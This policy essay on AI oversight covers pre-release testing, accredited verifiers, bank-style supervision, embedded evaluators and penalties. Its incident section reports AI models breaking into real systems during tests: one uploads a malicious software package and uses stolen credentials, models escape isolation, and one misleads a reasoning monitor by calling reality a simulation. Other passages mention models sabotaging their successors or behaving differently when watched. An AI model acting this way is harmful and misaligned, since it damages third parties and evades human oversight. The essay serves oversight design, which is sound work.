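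Two honest evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI reported in late September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people will install. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average and get worse in one respect. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether to judge a model by its average or its worst result.

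AISI needs the companies' consent to test their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. If developers can shut out an evaluator after an unwelcome finding, the evaluator is in a weak position to publish such findings.

### Tests that reached real systems

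Evaluators test how well a model can hack by removing its safeguards and telling it to attack a target. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The same outside partner had built all four as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a secret piece of information from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

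In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from several points in the record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took offensive action, and stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now thinks they reveal two faults in the models: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

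Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. Its tests for tendencies had missed this one, which was exposed by accident in exercises meant to measure a capability. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others as severe. When the researchers recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

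AISI had its own accident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had connected the models to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see the most they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to passages from the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

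An AI regulator would therefore need safety rules for its own laboratories and contractors. The obvious rule is to cut tests off from the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation can fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Evaluators should also tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, and watch the test closely enough to stop it.

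Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the talk of a simulation misled it. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A statute could impose similar requirements on everyone, including government testers, and require them to report accidents.

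Sealing the exercise and giving strict instructions make it less like the real world. Models can also behave differently when tested, so good behaviour in a laboratory is only partial evidence of how they will behave outside it.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and it never does the thing they are looking for. If each run is independent and has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, statisticians set this equal to 5%:

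(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than about 0.3% of runs. That would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million similar uses, though the true number could be far lower, even zero. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failure-free runs, so evaluators would need about three million of them to bring it down to one in a million.

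Even this limit assumes that real use resembles the test, and it usually does not.

Test runs are seldom fully independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the task, the evaluators have in effect sampled only 10 cases. The same calculation with 10 in place of 1,000 gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of tasks that produce failures. In one of Anthropic's incidents, for example, four runs of a single evaluation all attacked the same real target. NIST has argued in published guidance that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, which would show whether they assumed that runs were independent.

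Attackers also choose their requests and try again when they fail. If an attacker has a 5.7% chance of getting past a model's safeguards in one attempt, as in Gray Swan's chemical test of Gemini 4 Neon, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.943^20, or about 69%. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual figure could be higher if the attacker learns from each failure, or lower if the developer notices and closes the account.

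Finally, users put models in situations that nobody tested. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A million clean runs of its other exercises would have given little evidence about behaviour in that one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

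A bad result is often more conclusive than a good one. A model that completes a dangerous task once, under conditions an attacker could reproduce, has that capability. Evaluations therefore provide stronger grounds for refusing a release than for approving one, and a regulator that approves a model should state which dangers it tested for rather than call the model safe.

### Certifying the process instead of the model

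In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy conclude that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. They propose that an oversight body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead, and state openly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

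The Mythos Preview result supports certifying a company's process rather than a single version of a model. A certificate for the first version would have been out of date as soon as Anthropic produced the second, but a certified process could require the company to retest after any large change. An auditor can also check whether a company ran its tests, recorded the results and gave its safety staff the power to stop a release, even when scientists disagree about what the results mean.

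Bank supervisors have judged both results and processes. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to pay more money to shareholders, even though the bank had enough capital to get through the hypothetical recession. It did so because it found weaknesses in how Citigroup projected its revenue and losses.

A company can follow a sound process and still release a dangerous model, which is the objection to certifying only processes. Anthropic had an extensive process, with outside partners and checks before release, but it did not detect the recklessness of Mythos 5. A certificate might have reassured customers without changing the outcome. It could also protect a developer in a dispute with the regulator, since the developer could say it had done everything required.

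Congress could reduce this problem by making some test results binding within the process. The law might require a developer to withhold a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon if testers could bypass its safeguards in less than a stated time. The regulator would certify the process for most purposes, but would have evidence about a particular model when it needed to refuse one.

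### How California will accredit verifiers

If private organisations carry out the tests, somebody has to decide which of them are competent. California enacted two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

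An applicant to become a verifier will have to submit its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and can stay independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company under review, but the payment may not depend on the result. Developers can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, for example over false statements, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

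SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and the main legal incentive to do so is modest. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a much stronger incentive in an earlier draft, under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That presumption would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

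The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry. The registry may not open for more than two years, although Gadinis wrote in September that California had "registered the inspectors".

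SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A clean report would mostly be evidence that the developer followed the required procedure, and would not show that its model lacked dangerous capabilities.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but Gadinis makes the same point about standards. SB 813 only partly addresses the problem. It requires working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, and it directs the agency to consider existing ones. An earlier version would have let verifiers assess models against an "advanced safety standard", according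 to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the legislature dropped that term.

California's system also lacks an equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections of finished audits. Verifiers will send the state a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not include the results of their assessments. The agency could learn from a complaint or an accident that a verifier had missed a serious danger, but SB 813 does not require the agency to repeat any of the verifier's tests.

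## Continuing supervision after the first review

A pre-release review covers a model as it is at the time. The developer keeps changing the model afterwards and may already be using a stronger one internally. Bank regulators deal with a similar problem through supervision, the continuing examination of a company by officials who can see its records and question its staff. These officials use their own judgement to decide when to demand a change.

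Suppose a developer's software raises an alert whenever one of its AI agents behaves suspiciously, and the safety team is six weeks behind in reading the alerts. A supervisor could spot the backlog in a weekly report, ask why it had grown and tell the company to clear it within a month, even if no rule mentioned alerts. A rule-maker, by contrast, could hold a public consultation and then set a maximum backlog for every developer. An auditor would compare the company's practice with a written standard and report any breach. A prosecutor would need proof that the company had already broken the law.

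### How a bank examination works

The largest American banks have permanent teams of examiners. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Unlike the OCC, British regulators tend not to station examiners in banks' offices, since they can do most of the work remotely. The work follows a yearly cycle:

1. The team lists the bank's main risks and chooses subjects to examine closely.
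2. Throughout the year it reads the bank's internal reports, some of them daily, and meets managers and directors. Eisenbach and colleagues (2015), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, give an example of what examiners ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"
3. For each chosen subject, such as loans to property developers, examiners request files, check a sample and interview the people who made the loans. Sometimes they examine the same subject at several banks to see which one is out of line.
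4. If they find a serious fault, they send the bank a "matter requiring attention", and the bank replies with a plan for fixing it.
5. Examiners check the repair before they close the matter.

Bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (the best score) to 5. The usual rating covers capital, the quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can raise cash quickly) and sensitivity to market changes. A poor rating can make deposit insurance more expensive and stop the bank from buying another bank. The bank is not allowed to tell the public its rating.

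Managers take a private letter from supervisors seriously in large part because they know the supervisors can move on to an informal agreement and then a formal order, which is normally public.

### Peter Wills's case for supervising AI developers

In 2024 *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in AI developers' offices. Peter Wills developed the idea in a 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, and a shorter essay, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Wills is wary of supervision, because it gives individual officials a lot of power with limited oversight. He would use it only under three conditions:

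1. No other kind of regulation can achieve the aim.
2. The aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion.
3. Supervision could achieve the aim.

He argues that frontier AI meets all three. He wants supervision to reduce serious risks without holding back useful innovation. Congress would forbid companies to train models above a computing threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

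For the first condition, Wills points out that fixed rules quickly go out of date and that developers know far more than the government. His case is stronger for models used only inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the summer's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor long before anyone planned a release. Many risks also depend on company procedures that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use.

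But Wills's own test would rule out supervision if compulsory incident reports and occasional inspections of internal models were enough. They might be enough for dangers that testers already know how to measure, but they would be less useful for a fault like the backlog of alerts, which could appear between inspections without causing an incident.

On the second condition, Wills concedes that many of the gravest risks are still speculative. He sees this as a reason to prefer supervision, since officials can watch and learn before they impose strict rules. But the same uncertainty makes it harder to show that the benefits outweigh the danger of arbitrary decisions. An official who can delay a product over a concern that no rule covers could also delay it over a political quarrel, as some people suspected happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Written reasons and a quick appeal would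 help, but they would also reduce the flexibility that Wills values.

Companies share more information when they trust examiners to keep it private, but this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether examiners are too harsh or too lenient. Examiners could read the most sensitive files at the company's offices instead of taking copies, to reduce the risk of theft by hackers or spies.

The third condition depends on finding capable staff. Supervising five to ten developers would take 75 to 200 people if each team were as large as those that supervise the biggest banks. If each person cost the $1 million a year that Thomas expects to pay good AI engineers, the total would be $75 million to $200 million a year. A levy on the industry could cover that, but the developers are competing for the same people. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some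 of them.

To prevent capture, he suggests reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they have supervised. Both measures are harder to apply in a small industry. After two or three reassignments, a supervisor might have to wait before joining most of the possible employers.

### The evidence from finance

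Wills's third condition is only that supervision *could* work. Financial supervision has a long enough record to show what it has achieved and how it has failed.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The banks with more attention made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The comparison was possible because the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts received extra hours from supervisors, even after the researchers allowed for size, complexity and risk. A bank could therefore get more attention than a similar bank in another district simply because its neighbours were smaller.

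The districts did not assign supervisory attention at random, so a hidden difference between the banks may explain part of the result. The study also compared more supervision with less, rather than with no supervision. Still, it is evidence against the claim that close supervision must hold companies back. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a bank's ordinary losses regularly show examiners its risks, while an AI developer might have no serious accident until a disastrous one.

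Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect only some of these auditors because some governments refused to let its inspectors into their countries. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Before the inspections began, the two groups did not visibly differ.

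These are indirect measures of a good audit, and countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a right of entry can improve behaviour. The British institute AISI has no such right, and developers have recently refused it access to new models. An American inspector would also lack a right of entry if a company trained its models in a country that would not admit foreign officials.

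A right of entry is of little use if examiners don't check what they are told, as happened with Bernard Madoff. He claimed to invest his customers' money but paid earlier customers with money from later ones. The SEC's inspector general (2009), in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, found that the agency had received six substantial complaints over 16 years and conducted three examinations and two investigations. Staff never properly checked with an outside party that Madoff's trades had taken place. One team drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. Two SEC offices were examining the firm at the same time and didn't know it until Madoff told them. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that recorded share holdings and expected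 them to expose him within days, but they did not follow it up.

An AI examiner should check a developer's figures against records the developer does not control. A cloud provider, for example, can confirm how much computing power a developer rented, although it may not know what the developer used it for. A company with its own data centres would be harder to check. Examiners would need to read its internal logs and talk to its engineers separately.

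At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners found many faults, but the bank failed before it corrected them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable this had made it. They lowered its rating for governance and controls in August 2022 and began preparing an informal agreement, but had not delivered it by the following March, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day and the bank failed. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

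The review partly attributed the delay to a change of policy that had led staff to collect more evidence before acting. Its author, Michael Barr, was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and favoured stricter rules, so others may reasonably dispute that explanation. The delay itself is documented, and an AI developer may release several models in seven months.

The remedy is to decide in advance what happens if a company misses a deadline. If the developer in the earlier example had not cleared its backlog of alerts within a month, it might have to stop its agents from changing important code without a person's approval. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more elaborate version for models that companies use internally. A government office would send reports of danger to specialist groups with prepared responses, and a model's controls would tighten as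 its risk score rose. One of the scores is:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1, relative to the most independent and most widely used systems in the industry. A model that took 10^26 operations to train, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, has a score of 8 × 10^24. If the company connects the model to many more of its systems and the model's reach rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold and the model needs stricter controls.

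The formula is simple, but its inputs require judgement, and a developer would have an incentive to argue that its model's reach was only 0.3. Mehta accepts that the scores are estimates and suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

### ARI's examiners and quarterly reports

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed plan for supervising AI. The plan would cover developers that had begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their duties would apply to internal use as well as public releases.

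The government would examine every covered developer from the start. One team would test the models, and another, based on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks, would examine safety practices. Each team could catch faults that the other might miss, such as a developer doing nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, which testers could find, or never running a required test, which examiners could find. Examiners would also judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough, a decision that ARI would never leave to a private body.

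Private verifiers could take over some of the examinations if enough good ones emerged. At first, each developer would choose a verifier to examine it alongside the government. Later, two verifiers might do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controlled, and officials would inspect the verifiers' work, as the PCAOB does with auditors. The government would always do some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills. But ARI's plan would need government examiners from the first day, and ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory to recruit them.

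Developers would also report to the government every quarter on how much of their research AI was doing. ARI singles out this subject because automated research could speed up progress in every dangerous field, faster than regulators could update their standards. The reports would include auditable figures, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' work that people checked.

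The second figure needs careful interpretation. Suppose AI agents make thousands of changes to a company's code and ten of them are harmful. If people check a random 2% of the changes, the chance that they see at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If they check 10%, the chance rises to about 65%. Reviewers who see a harmful change must still recognise the harm. ARI would therefore also require companies to report whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they can step in before the company uses it.

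Between quarterly reports, a developer would have to tell the government about any material change in its research automation within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted this deadline from the SEC's Form 8-K, the current report that a listed company must normally file within four business days of events such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of its chief executive. After a computer break-in, the four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision.

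Some of the events that companies must report to the SEC are easy to date, such as a chief executive's departure. Research automation may increase gradually over months, so an AI regulator would have to define a material change numerically. It might require a notice whenever the share of computing power that AI systems use on their own rises by ten percentage points. Otherwise a developer could honestly say it had not noticed a turning point.

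The SEC publishes current reports, so investors, journalists and rival companies can look for mistakes. Most of ARI's reports would stay confidential. The public would see only summaries on safety, testing and oversight, and a yearly government report on the whole industry. Confidentiality is reasonable for details that would help a competitor or a spy, but it would leave the regulator to find most errors alone. ARI would protect whistleblowers and penalise knowingly false statements. It would not penalise a developer just for making a truthful report, which removes one reason to hide bad news.

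### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Congress has not created government examiners for AI, but two developers have invited private evaluators into their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators and compared them to bank supervisors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks.

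METR can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was deleted.

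These terms give METR much more freedom than it had at OpenAI in June. METR (2026) reported that month that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning.

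Critics doubt that METR can restrain a company the way a bank supervisor can. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses those ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. After Gyges wrote in mid-September, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. This answers part of the criticism, but METR still cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

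Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to be its second embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The Gujarat trial, in which auditors chosen and paid by polluting plants hid most violations, is a good reason to change the funding before this arrangement becomes normal.

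OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on agreed subjects for limited periods:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, during training as well as internal use.
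- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a narrow assessment for a judgement on the whole company.

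Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. A fixed subject helps a small team finish its work, but the team may never see a fault like the backlog of alerts if it lies outside that subject.

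Access alone does not guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

### Who can publish, redact and compel

| | Bank examiners | Examiners under ARI's plan | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes? | The regulator, but mostly only formal orders | The government, in a yearly report on research automation | METR | Each assessor |
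| Who can withhold details? | The regulator | The government | Anthropic, in categories set in advance | OpenAI, if they are confidential |
| Who has legal power to demand access? | The regulator | The government | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who has legal power to demand a repair? | The regulator | The government | Nobody | Nobody |

Private evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can, but they have less power over the company. Publicity can still lead to changes. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risk that its models would automate research, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. Publicity works best on a company that cares about its reputation and has time to respond, and is a weak remedy when a company has to choose between fixing a dangerous internal model and keeping its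 lead over a rival.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because the pledge allows either, a company could meet it with an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures and never tests a model. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot may well satisfy the accord even though it does not give assessors the access Altman promised. The accord therefore seems to require less than Anthropic has already given METR.

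*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and is least reliable when the stakes are highest. A developer that faced an unwelcome demand over years of work could withdraw, reorganise itself or move the work to another country. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should refuse to deal with developers that reject supervision. This could put pressure on a company that rents its computers and needs new investment, but would have much less effect on Google, which owns its data centres and can pay for its own research.

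## Fines, corrective orders and the power to stop a model

METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but it cannot fine the company or make it withdraw a model. A government can do both, and it has other sanctions to choose from:

- A fine punishes a company and warns others not to copy it.
- An order to repay gains, which lawyers call disgorgement, takes back the profit a company made by breaking the law. A related order, restitution, makes the company compensate the people who lost money.
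- A corrective order tells a company to fix a specified fault.
- A stop order forbids a company to release a product, or makes it withdraw one already on sale.
- A bar keeps a person out of certain jobs or out of the whole industry.
- Loss of permission to operate closes the business, or the regulated part of it.
- Criminal penalties, including prison, punish deliberate offences. Prosecutors have to prove these beyond reasonable doubt.

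A fine protects the public only if the threat of it persuades a developer not to release a dangerous model in the first place.

### How the SEC and FINRA punish companies

In the financial year to September 2024, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $8.2 billion, according to its annual results. About $6.1 billion of this was repayment of gains, with interest, and $2.1 billion was fines. It also obtained orders barring 124 people from serving as directors or officers of public companies.

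More than half of the $8.2 billion came from a single case against Terraform Labs, a cryptocurrency company. Terraform was already bankrupt, and the SEC agreed to let customers who had lost money collect first. The total is therefore a better measure of what courts ordered than of what companies paid.

The SEC can also suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing, before it has proved anything. In the 1970s it kept one Canadian company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one short order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Any emergency power over AI models will need a similar limit, or a regulator could make a temporary order permanent without having to justify it.

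FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its member firms and bar individual brokers. In June 2021 it fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered the firm to pay customers about $12.6 million. FINRA found that Robinhood had given customers false information, suffered serious outages and approved people for risky options trading when it should have refused them. A month later Robinhood went public at a valuation of about $32 billion.

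### Penalties in the AI laws and bills

| Law or bill | Violation | Fine | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking the law's reporting rules or the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court |
| New York's RAISE Act | Breaking its safety and reporting rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, in court |
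| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Releasing a model without taking part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day | Federal government |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Breaking its reporting and audit rules | Up to $1 million a day per violation | Federal or state attorney general, in court |
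| FRONTIER Act, July text | Ignoring an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day per violation | US attorney general, in court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Having no way to shut a model down | Up to $2 million a day | Department of Homeland Security |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ignoring a shutdown order | Up to $20 million a day | Department of Homeland Security |

These figures are maximums, except in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, where $1 million a day is the minimum, as the security company ObjectSecurity notes. A minimum stops officials from settling for a token sum, but it can be harsh on a developer that made an honest mistake about whether the law covered its model.

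California's attorney general enforces SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A developer can break that law by failing to follow its own safety framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, but it would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which should make violations easier to find.

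The FRONTIER Act has a third, much smaller fine. A large developer would owe $10,000 a day if it failed to register with the Commerce Department, gave false information in its registration or paid its fee late. Over a full year that comes to $3.65 million, less than the combined yearly pay of four of the engineers Thomas wants an AI regulator to hire.

The most important gap in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill is that it does not expressly require developers to make recommended corrections. A private verifier would assess each very large developer at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. A developer that skipped these steps could be fined $1 million a day. But if the verifier thought the response inadequate,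 officials could go to court only if the developer had also broken another duty, such as following its own framework. Otherwise they would have to wait until the danger was grave enough for an emergency order.

Bank supervisors would send a written notice and then a formal order in this situation. The FRONTIER Act could similarly let the Commerce Department turn a verifier's recommendation into a corrective order, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

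### When does a fine deter?

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. A fine therefore deters it only if:

chance of punishment × fine > gain from the violation

Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by releasing a model before the law allows, and has a 50% chance of being fined. (Both figures are invented.) The fine must exceed $600 million to outweigh the gain on average, because half of $600 million is $300 million. The table compares three possible fines, the last for a developer with a yearly turnover of $60 billion.

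| Fine | Total | Expected loss at a 50% chance | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | $15 million | No |
| 3% of $60 billion | $1.8 billion | $900 million | Yes |

The two smaller fines would not deter violations even if punishment were certain. A fine of $1.8 billion would still deter them if the chance of punishment fell to about 17%, because the expected fine would be about $300 million.

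A percentage fine also adjusts to the size of the company. Under the EU's rule, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, which could take 30% of a year's revenue from a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. Like the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, a fine based on turnover would have little effect on a company with rich investors and few sales, unless the law used yearly spending when that was higher.

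Making the developer repay its gains would help but would not be enough on its own. If the developer in the example had to hand back the $300 million whenever it was caught, it would still keep the money half the time. The fine on top of repayment would need to exceed $300 million, compared with $600 million if there were no repayment. The gain would also be hard to measure. The SEC can often work out how much a fraudster made from a trade, but a developer's gain from an early release might be a lead over its rivals that earns it money years later.

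Daily fines for ignoring an order are more effective, because a public release is easy to see and punishment is close to certain. If the $300 million came from releasing a model 30 days early, the developer would gain $10 million a day, which is the maximum fine for one violation of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. A developer certain of paying the maximum would break even. The bill's other penalties would make compliance the better choice, because a court would have to order the developer to comply, and anyone who wilfully broke the emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. The penalties would be less of a deterrent to secret internal use, because officials might never find out about it.

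### Where fines stop working

A fine cannot undo an epidemic and, like an award of damages, it cannot collect more than a company has. The SEC's $4.5 billion order against Terraform, for example, was worth little because the company had already failed.

Rich companies present the opposite problem. A $1 million fine would be about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. A developer could reasonably treat such a fine as a cost of doing business. The AI Now Institute observed that large technology companies treat Federal Trade Commission fines this way.

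Fines also fall on shareholders, most of whom had no say in the decision, while the executive who approved the release may have earned a bonus for it. Barring individuals from the industry would penalise that executive directly, but few of the AI proposals include it. Thomas comes close by proposing licensed safety officers, who could lose their licences for signing a false evaluation. His plan would do less about a chief executive who overruled an honest safety officer, but a statute could allow regulators to bar that person too.

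### Does SEC enforcement deter fraud?

Evidence that enforcement deters fraud is indirect, because researchers cannot observe the frauds that people decided not to commit. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) found that US companies near an SEC office, or in areas where the agency had recently been more active, were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. This suggests that managers respond to the chance of being caught, although companies near SEC offices may differ in other ways.

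*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close examination, so frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were more likely to come out. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the fine in the example would have to exceed $900 million.

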